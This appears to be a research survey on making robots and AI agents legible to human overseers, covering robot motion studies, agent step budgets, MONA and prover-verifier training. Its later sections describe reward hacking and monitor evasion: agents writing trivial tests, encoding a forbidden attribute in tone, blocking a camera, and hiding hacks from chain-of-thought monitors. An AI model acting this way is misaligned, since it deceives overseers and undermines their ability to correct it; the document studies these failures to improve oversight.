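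Stronger smoothing does the most harm on tasks that need sudden changes, since the smoothest possible controller always gives the same command. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that reward on Ant fell as they strengthened the penalty, because the task gives points for speed. Ahn and colleagues compared the two CAPS terms at equal levels of smoothness and found little difference in reward under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more reward under strong smoothing. This is probably because it restricts changes only in the directions the robot moves.

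### What the studies measured

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict or supervise the robots. Christmann and colleagues measured reward and oscillation, as did *DAMPER* (2026), a method that gives reward priority over smoothness. Mysore and colleagues also measured tracking error and electric current. Kobayashi and Yamanaka measured joint movement, torque, work and stability, and Ahn and colleagues measured success rates, sensitivity to noise and training time. Lee and colleagues warn that unpredictable behaviour in robots and self-driving cars is likely to be dangerous, but they measured only reward and the average change in action.

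Testing people's responses requires a different kind of experiment. For example, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people shared a hallway with a robot. It recorded both the participants' opinions and how abruptly they moved.

Two of the robot tests are relevant to correction, which is part of oversight. The drone's tracking error measures how closely it followed its pilot's commands, and the error was larger with CAPS than with Neuroflight. With smoothing, the four-legged robot stayed upright through sudden commands that made it fall under the ordinary controller. A supervisor stepping in to prevent an accident is likely to give a sudden command. Smoothing can therefore make a correction less precise or safer to carry out, depending on the robot and the method.

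Smoothness mainly helps an observer predict what a robot will do in the next moment. Suppose a robot receives 50 commands a second, each between −1 and 1, and no command differs from the last by more than 0.1. The robot can still go from one extreme to the other in 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. A smoothness penalty guarantees even less, because it discourages large changes without forbidding them.

Removing oscillation could make a robot's destination clearer when the oscillation is large enough to see. The unsmoothed arm in Ahn's experiment rarely settled near its target, so a spectator might not have known where it was meant to go. Much of the drone's oscillation may have stayed in the motors, since Neuroflight's turns followed the pilot's requests closely.

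### A smooth path can hide its goal

A robot is driving down a corridor towards a junction where it will turn right. A steering command of 0 means straight ahead, and positive numbers mean right. The robot sends zeros until it reaches the junction, then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The path is smooth, but a robot about to turn left would have sent the same zeros before the junction. An observer who thinks the two turns equally likely can't tell which one is coming until the turn begins.

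The robot could reveal its goal earlier by drifting towards the right-hand wall, with commands of 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, before making the same turn. This path is smooth too, but its commands change by 1.0 in total, against 0.6 for the first. The temporal term therefore favours the first path, which reveals the goal later.

Smoothing can also reveal a goal slightly sooner. A robot that can steer abruptly could make the same turn with three commands of 0.3. The smooth turn takes five smaller commands and starts about one step earlier, which gives the watcher an extra tenth of a second at ten commands a second.

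A penalty can reward clear goals only if it includes some model of the observer. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, cite CAPS as a related method but add such a model. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + α · log P(true policy | s, a)

Here Q is the reward the agent expects from the action, P is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to the agent's true policy after seeing the action, and α sets how much weight clarity gets. On a small grid with goals in three corners, the ordinary agent walked to a wall next to its goal and followed it, even when the wall also led to another goal. The adjusted agent chose a wall that led to only one goal.

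In a second test, the agent moved through a tunnel, collecting cells of one colour out of four and avoiding obstacles. The observer had to infer the target colour.

| Weight on clarity (α) | Observer's probability for the true colour | Share of available reward | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

Without the extra term, the observer did little better than the 0.25 it would get by guessing. Most of the improvement came by α = 1. Raising α to 5 helped the observer only slightly more and caused many more collisions. The observer was a program that knew all four of the agent's possible policies, whereas a person watching an unfamiliar robot would not know them.

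## Robot motion that people can read

Some roboticists have designed robot motion specifically to be legible, then asked people to guess where a robot was heading. Their experiments are the most direct evidence available on what observers infer from movement, and a few also test whether human-like movement helps.

### Reaching for one of two objects

In 2013 Dragan and colleagues studied a robot reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Dragan and Srinivasa later described the experiment in full and presented a method for generating the movements.

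The method starts from the path an observer would expect, which they take to be the one with the lowest cost:

C = ½ ∫ speed² dt

For a movement of fixed duration, the cost is lowest when the hand goes straight to its target at a steady speed. Covering 10 units in 10 seconds this way has a cost of 5, compared with 7.2 for a curved path of 12 units in the same time. Engineers often use this cost to make motion smooth, so by this measure the smoothest path is also the most predictable. But when two objects lie in nearly the same direction, that path leaves it unclear which one the hand is reaching for.

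To make the path legible, a program repeatedly shifts it slightly in whatever direction raises the legibility score, so the path gradually bends away from the other object. Animators exaggerate movement for the same reason, but here the exaggeration results from raising the score, without anyone programming it. With three objects in a row, the path to the middle one stays straight, because bending either way would suggest a neighbour. The legible path may pass closer to a nearby obstacle than people expect.

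In an online study, the researchers showed 432 people videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for a target either directly or with an exaggerated motion. Some viewers imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A correct guess scored more points the earlier it came, and a wrong guess scored none.

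The exaggerated reaches scored 6.75 on average and the direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The direct reaches matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The more legible reaches were therefore less predictable, but the choice of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure.

HERB was an exception, because viewers found its direct reach no more predictable than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object. Whether people find a movement predictable depends on what they believe the robot can do.

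### How far to exaggerate

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits the path's cost C to a maximum β so that the path doesn't stray too far. In the example above, a maximum of 6 would allow a path of up to about 10.95 units at a steady speed, roughly 10 per cent longer than the direct one.

They tested seven settings of β with the moving dot and collected usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose with β up to 40 and then levelled off. β explained about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the earlier experiment.

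The researchers had expected legibility to fall again at the highest setting, 320, but it did not fall significantly. Most viewers at that setting had stopped the video near the beginning, so their scores gave little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement and then named the target. They were more confident and more often right at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

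The limit on C restricts movement much as a smoothness penalty does. It helps here because another part of the method already pushes the path away from the wrong object. Without that push, the program would return the direct path.

### Whether human-like movement is enough

The videos of the person are a simple test of whether human movement is legible by default. One showed a natural reach and the other a reach exaggerated to the right, with the head cropped out so that viewers couldn't use the eyes as a cue. Viewers read the exaggerated reach better, even though the natural one was ordinary human movement. The difference was smaller than for the dot or HERB, perhaps because people lose confidence when a person moves even slightly oddly. HERB's wrist turned like a human wrist in both of its videos, but the difference between its two paths remained.

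Some roboticists have assumed that human-like motion is legible. Lamb and others, for example, made this assumption when they built controllers from recordings of human movement, according to *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022).

In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) looked for features of human movement that might make robot motion easier to read. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and worked on a laptop. In the other, he watched, and participants tried to make their target clear through movement alone.

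When people tried to communicate, their average reach time rose from 650 to 750 ms. Their hands opened widest 59 per cent of the way through the reach instead of 71 per cent, though none of them mentioned this change afterwards. They often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from the top, but rarely made large detours.

The researchers then gave these features to a simulated robot and had 30 people guess its target while it moved. The changes in duration and grip made guesses faster and more accurate. The timing of the hand opening had no effect, although people had altered it consistently. Exaggerating the path made guesses worse.

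The duration result is some of the best evidence that a change in speed can help people read a goal. But it came from people who were trying to communicate, and a general speed limit would slow every movement, whether or not its target was ambiguous. The exaggeration result conflicts with the HERB experiment. The amount of exaggeration may explain the conflict, since too much can confuse people. The robot's appearance may also explain it, since Kebüde and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple, straight motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human the robot looked.

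Speed profiles have had less success. Most robots speed up and slow down at a constant rate. Animators prefer "slow in, slow out", in which a movement starts gently and eases to a stop, because it looks more alive. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in a house where 38 people helped a wheeled robot collect cups. Each person saw each profile twice and rated the robot after every round. To keep attention off the robot's movement, the researchers told participants they were studying how it took objects from people.

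The profiles made no significant difference to how human, alive, likeable, intelligent or safe the robot seemed. The slow-in, slow-out profile scored lower on a single question about predictability, at 3.70 against 3.96 out of 5. This was probably due to a fault that made the robot get stuck and turn on the spot in 17 of the 76 slow-in, slow-out rounds, compared with 4 of the 76 other rounds.

This is weak evidence about legibility, because nobody had to guess a destination and the robot followed the same route every time. The two profiles also differed less than intended, since the robot's momentum softened its starts and stops in both conditions. The study does show that people busy with a task may not notice a more natural speed profile.

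Schulz and colleagues describe two earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people found a drone's intentions easier to understand when it combined slow in, slow out with curved paths and preparatory movements, so the speed profile may not have caused the improvement. In the other, people stepped through still frames of a moving robot at their own pace. They spent longest on frames in which it was slowing down, as robots do at the end of every slow in, slow out movement. This suggests that those frames were the hardest to predict.

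### Correcting a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how people supervise a robot. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it needed help. They believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that their pay depended on its success, but it followed a script and everyone received full pay.

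The researchers divided participants into six groups of ten. The arm would have succeeded by itself in 75 per cent of trials for three groups and in 25 per cent for the other three. At each success rate, one group saw direct movements, one saw legible movements, and one saw deliberately misleading movements that first headed towards other holes. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest on the bench near the right hole.

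Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to bring earlier and more accurate corrections, but they found no evidence of either. The robot's competence had a much clearer effect.

| Movement | Robot's own success rate | Average time before correction | Share of path remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 75% | 13.6 s | 16% |
| Direct | 75% | 13.5 s | 14% |
| Legible | 25% | 14.8 s | 4% |
| Direct | 25% | 14.3 s | 5% |

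People stepped in earlier with the competent robot than with the less competent one. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and reacted to any sign of a mistake, but gave the other robot the benefit of the doubt.

Legibility may have made so little difference because people corrected the arm late. The table shows that, on average, they let it complete at least 84 per cent of its path first, and an early clue is of little use to someone who waits that long. Legible motion also distinguishes one hole from another, so it may not reveal that the arm is about to drop a shape beside the right hole.

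The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The timing analysis also treats 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Accuracy is harder to interpret, because two of the published measures don't fit together.

| Measure, as published | Robot with 75% success | Robot with 25% success |
|---|---|---|
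| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The less competent robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes per person. If people had missed 11.3 per cent of the failures, they would have left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, not 4.1 per cent. The figures nearly agree if the labels of the top two rows are swapped. Missing 4.1 per cent of the 48 failures leaves about two among nearly 18 uncorrected trials, or 11 per cent, which is close to 11.3. The competent robot's figures also fit much better after the swap.

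Wang and colleagues conclude that people missed more of the incompetent robot's failures. If the labels are swapped, people missed 7.1 per cent of the competent robot's failures and 4.1 per cent of the incompetent robot's. That would support the researchers' original prediction that people relax when a robot usually succeeds. The result for needless corrections may need a similar check. Legibility had no significant effect on any of these measures, whether or not the labels are swapped.

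The researchers also found that harder pushes on the arm went with slightly more precise placement in every group. With the incompetent robot, this correlation was significantly weaker for legible movements than for direct ones. A program that learns from corrections might assume that a firm push is a careful one, and legible motion would make that assumption less reliable.

Legible motion may be more useful to a partner than to a supervisor. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion improved performance, fluency, trust and comfort when people and a robot shared a physical task. A partner who knows the robot's target early can start on something else. Wang's participants had nothing else to do and could still correct the arm near the end.

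Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating a motion's predictability partly from how often people let it continue without stepping in. But Wang's participants responded to the robot's record as well as its movement, so the same motion could seem more or less predictable depending on how often the robot had failed before.

### Generating legible motion with diffusion models

Recent methods learn legible movement from examples. Many use a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path like those in its training data.

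Shi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on curved paths to a target, each labelled from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). A user picks a number on this scale, the model draws a path with that degree of legibility, and a second model turns the path into robot commands. At the most legible setting in a flat, two-object simulation, a score for distance from the wrong object was 27 to 34 per cent higher than with an ordinary diffusion model. The robot reached its target every time. They didn't report path length or test the movements on people.

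A robot doesn't need to exaggerate its movements when its target is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), a program draws an ellipse covering the robot and the area around its target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The researchers left the original diffusion model unchanged and trained small add-on networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of 200 demonstrations.

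They compared this method, SCDP, with an ordinary diffusion model and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser, which always steers away from the wrong object. The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures distance from the wrong block, weighted toward early moments. Efficiency is based on path length, with 0 for the longest path in the training data and 1 for the shortest.

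| Method | Ambiguous scene: separation | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: separation | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| SCDP | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

All three methods reached the target more than 98 per cent of the time, but legible motion required longer paths. SCDP took longer paths only in ambiguous scenes and was the most efficient method in clear ones. For a wheeled robot in an ambiguous room, Legibility Diffuser's efficiency was 0.02, meaning its paths were about as long as the longest in the training data.

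Separation is a doubtful measure of legibility, because a robot can increase it by swinging further and further from the wrong object. People who watched the most exaggerated dot began to doubt that it was heading for either object. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues plan user studies but had not run any when they published.

### Showing users what a robot has inferred

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested legible motion on people who were controlling the robot themselves. In shared autonomy, a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. The method is meant for people with motor impairments. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from a direct movement which one the robot has guessed.

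The robot scores each possible movement a by comparing how likely a user would be to make it for the guessed target and for the most easily confused alternative:

legibility = log P(a | guessed target) − log P(a | closest alternative)

Suppose someone who wants the tissues would make a certain movement with probability 0.30, and someone who wants the cup would make it with probability 0.10. The movement's score is the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, log 3, or about 1.1. A direct movement with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.24 scores only 0.04. The robot multiplies the score by a weight and adds it to a measure of progress towards the target. It can do this at every step and so respond as the user changes direction.

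Twenty people tried the method in a simulation that paused halfway so they could say which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance they were right in 54 per cent of trials, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a medium weight on legibility they were right in 96 per cent, and with a high weight in 99 per cent. They thought the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance, 96 per cent with the medium weight and 99 per cent with the high weight.

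Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their average joystick input by 27 per cent but lengthened each reach by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because the reaches took longer, total input per reach fell by less, about 18 per cent. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

People did not always prefer more legible motion. In the simulation, some found the robot too assertive at the high weight and preferred working with it at the medium one, even though its movements were slightly less clear at that setting.

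These results are much better than those for the robot that Wang's participants corrected. Liu's users were already steering, so they could act on an early clue at once by letting go of the joystick or pushing the other way. In the simulation, Liu also asked users directly what the robot had inferred, which Wang did not do.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confidently wrong, the case that matters most for oversight. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but their system also gives the robot more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to its target. The weight on the user's input falls from 0.6 to as little as 0.2, so the user may see the mistake early and still have trouble correcting it.

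### Designing for an observer or imposing a limit

An observer model accounts for the robot's other possible goals, so the robot can use it to decide when to bend its path and when to go straight. A speed limit or smoothness penalty ignores those other goals. In Liu's experiment, using an observer model greatly improved people's understanding but took 12 per cent more time. No comparable measurement exists for a human-like limit. The closest test, of slow-in, slow-out driving, found no benefit on any of its five scales.

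The observer model has to be right, though, and most are based on a researcher's intuition. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, propose a way to check them with fewer experiments. Researchers show people part of each robot movement in a fixed set and record how many guess the goal, then compare any formula's scores with those guesses. Testing ten formulas against each other in the usual way would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues also found that legibility depends on the viewing angle, so a movement that is clear from the front may be ambiguous from the side.

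SLOT-V is meant to train the observer model on people's guesses, but in their experiments Wallkötter and colleagues trained it on scores from existing formulas. The results show that the model can imitate those formulas, but not that it predicts people's guesses any better.

An observer model also needs a list of possible goals, while a human-like limit does not. Designers can combine the two approaches, as Dragan and Srinivasa did when they capped how far a legible path could stray from the expected one. Adding a speed limit to legible motion could also give people more time to respond. Kebüde's result for slower reaches suggests this might help, but none of these experiments varied speed and legibility separately while people supervised a robot.

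## Language-model agents: limits on speed, steps and planning

A language-model agent writes code or operates a computer by sending commands and messages. It might search a folder, edit a file, run a test and email the result, reading the computer's response after each step. Unlike StarCraft agents and robot arms, these agents act through text that people can read directly, and many also write out their reasoning as they work.

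Slowing a language-model agent also does less harm than slowing a StarCraft agent, whose opponent keeps building during the delay. A half-written program usually doesn't change while the agent waits, so most of the loss is time.

The harder problem is volume, because one person may be responsible for many agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can review it. Long before anything visibly goes wrong, reviewers can start to trust the output without checking it and approve repeated requests by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

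### Step budgets and rate limits

The nearest equivalent of AlphaStar's action cap is a step budget, which stops an agent after a set number of actions. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), each attempt at a coding task had a limit of 200 steps, two hours and two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An agent that used all its steps and time would average one step every 36 seconds, which a person might be able to follow. Ten such agents working at once would average one step every 3.6 seconds. One version of the system gave a coder and a tester 200 steps each, so a single attempt could take up to 400 steps.

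Those limits were set for the experiment rather than to help someone supervise the agent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, proposes separate limits on tool calls, tokens, time and risk, partly for oversight. An agent that reaches a limit must stop, ask for help or undo its work. A reviewer can then read a record of every command and its output.

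A budget has an advantage over an emergency off switch because it runs out whatever the agent is doing. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that designers must specify in advance which events will trigger the switch, and that they often can't do this for an agent working in unfamiliar situations. But an agent can still do serious damage in its first few steps, long before its budget runs out.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much an agent does. A StarCraft command moves some units or starts a building, whereas one computer command can run a script that rewrites thousands of files. An agent trained under a tight step budget would have a reason to pack more into each command, making each one harder to review.

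When agents can hand work to other agents, the budget has to cover all of them. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, subtracts a helper's budget from the parent agent's, so they can't spend the same budget twice. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning a helper a negative one.

*Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, and treats budgets as a way to control costs. One common tool records the cost of a request only after the model has answered, so it can block only the requests that come after the one that broke the limit. In some tests, the cap saved nothing because the model finished before reaching it.

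Rate limits restrict how often an agent can send requests. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in AI systems, kept the services' rate limits because human operators face them too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 46.9 per cent, although it ran into rate limits in 16.4 per cent of its attempts. Measuring the limits' effect on performance would require running the same model without them.

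None of these works tested whether a limit helped a person notice or correct a mistake. No such test of step budgets or rate limits has turned up elsewhere, so the idea that these limits help oversight remains a plausible guess.

### Pauses for approval

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents show the user a plan before consequential work and ask for confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside their usual scope. The user should be able to interrupt or take over. The agent should explain its actions and prefer ones it can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. For low-risk browsing, a log and a later check may be enough.

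*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review an agent's requests less carefully when it pauses for approval too often or when they are under time pressure. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person approving a step also has to judge it as an expert would, foresee its side effects and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Current interfaces do little to help.

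Reviewers can work carefully and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. The reviewers ran tests and inspected outputs, but they often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they did have. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. A longer pause would probably not have helped reviewers who already believed they had checked enough.

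*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check a computer-using agent from a record of its actions. Users had difficulty because the agent made assumptions they had to discover for themselves, and because their own idea of a correct result changed as they went along. A slower agent would make the same assumptions, so how the record presents them may matter more than how fast the agent acts.

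Developers do much of their oversight before an agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the results. Limiting an agent's speed directly helps only with watching it live.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that research has not established when an agent should stop and involve a person, especially one who supervises many agents. It recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how hard they have to think and whether the system recovers, none of which can be measured by counting approval buttons.

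### Working through a human screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Like AlphaStar with its limited camera, they have to work through an interface that people know. A spectator can watch them open a menu or fill in a form, instead of reading a command that does the same thing in one step.

People don't always keep up with an agent's actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with hidden terms. The display showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

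Supervision still helped the agents avoid manipulation, mostly because people were cautious. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling to the end, so they could avoid a trap without recognising it. But scrolling is a weak clue to what an agent has read, since some agents receive a page's full text without scrolling. These results don't show whether people would supervise an agent better through a screen than through a list of its commands, because that would require comparing the two on the same tasks.

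### MONA: planning only as far as the overseer can follow

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how an agent learns to plan instead of how fast it acts. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method developed at Google DeepMind to address reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The hardest cases to detect take several steps, none of which earns the reward alone.

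Farquhar and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's Move 37 could be both baffling and good because winning at Go was exactly what its designers wanted. Most rewards match what designers want less exactly, and they note that even in StarCraft, someone who rewards winning may be assuming a cap on actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

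MONA replaces the second part:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only steps that the overseer expects to help.

Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct, and the program then earns 0.5 because it passes only half of them. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, but the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA bases the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no incentive to write trivial ones.

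The first experiment gave this task to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Another model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

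In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data the researchers built, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was changed to English. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

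The third experiment was a small grid world in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could push in both boxes if it used one to block the camera first. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so pushing in the second box increased the total if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but the researchers could still find a planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

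The approval must not depend on results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval. The agent soon learned to cheat again by signaling nationality to the copy.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, but in Farquhar and colleagues' coding and loan tasks the lost reward came from cheating. Missing a brilliant plan because the overseer failed to recognise it would be a more serious loss, and they think MONA would struggle to produce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. None of their three tasks contained such a plan, so they did not measure this loss.

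The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems and suggests improving monitoring first. MONA also can't stop cheating within one step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. The paper therefore advises making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A step budget that encourages an agent to put more into each command would work against this advice.

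Oversight in these experiments was automated. Language models judged the tests and monitored the loan applications, and in the grid world the approval came from a policy already known to behave well. MONA kept the agents from learning plans that were not approved during training, but no one has tested whether people would find the agents' plans easier to follow.

### Prover-verifier training: solutions that are easier to check

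An earlier OpenAI project did test how well people could check a model's work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, whereas for Dragan and Srinivasa's robots, legibility meant that an observer could infer the robot's goal.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to give correct answers to school maths problems, with no reward for clarity. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People were slower and less accurate with this model's solutions than with those it had written before this training.

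To fix this, the researchers trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. In its helpful role, the prover was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In its sneaky role, it was trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier would mistake for correct ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest misleading ones.

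The most successful version of the reward put persuading the verifier ahead of being right. The table applies it to four invented solutions from the helpful prover. The verifier's scores are relative to the group average.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a wrong but convincing one. This may explain part of the accuracy loss, because training then discourages methods that work but that the verifier can't check. But a version that always rewarded correct solutions more than wrong ones trained less well.

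Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than before training, and its solutions were as easy to check. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and show it in graphs but don't give a single overall figure.

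Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

The method also produced a sneaky prover that was good at writing convincing mistakes. People became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The main results are limited to school maths with known answers, and checking a finished calculation in 45 seconds is much easier than following an agent through hundreds of commands.

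Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the legibility tax by keeping its reasoning separate from the proof it shows to a reader. OpenAI's later *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used GPT-4o to read the written reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and look for reward hacking in coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light.

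### Google's result from training on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which such pressure made a model's reasoning less informative. That month, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to safety and security for Gemini 4 Argon. Anca Dragan also helped define legibility for robots.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4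 per cent.

If those signs reflect the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by what it wrote would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable Google run, the reward was no longer computed from the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But a model can hide information without such pressure. In MONA's loan task, the researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and encoded it in the text's tone, probably because the model already tended not to mention it.

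A penalty on what an agent writes differs from a limit on what it can do. Suppose an honest solution earns a reward of 0.8 and a shortcut earns 1.0, or 0.95 if the agent can't reason about it openly. The table compares a penalty of 0.4 for mentioning the shortcut with a limit that makes the shortcut impossible, for example by stopping the agent from editing the tests.

| Choice | No intervention | Mentioning it costs 0.4 | Shortcut blocked |
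|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

If an agent is penalized for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, its best choice is to take the shortcut without mentioning it, so it keeps cheating and the supervisor loses the evidence. Blocking the shortcut instead makes the honest solution the best choice, and the agent gains nothing by changing what it writes. AlphaStar's action cap was a limit of this kind. The agent may still find a shortcut that the limit doesn't cover, but the supervisor is then more likely to see it in the agent's written reasoning than under a penalty.

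Penalties on visible behaviour can work when that behaviour is what the designer wants to change. A smoothness penalty on a robot applies directly to its commands, so the robot has to issue smoother commands to satisfy it. In prover-verifier training, the written solution is what people have to check, and the reward also uses the known answer. Written reasoning, by contrast, is useful mainly as evidence about what the agent is doing, and a model can change this reasoning without changing what it does.
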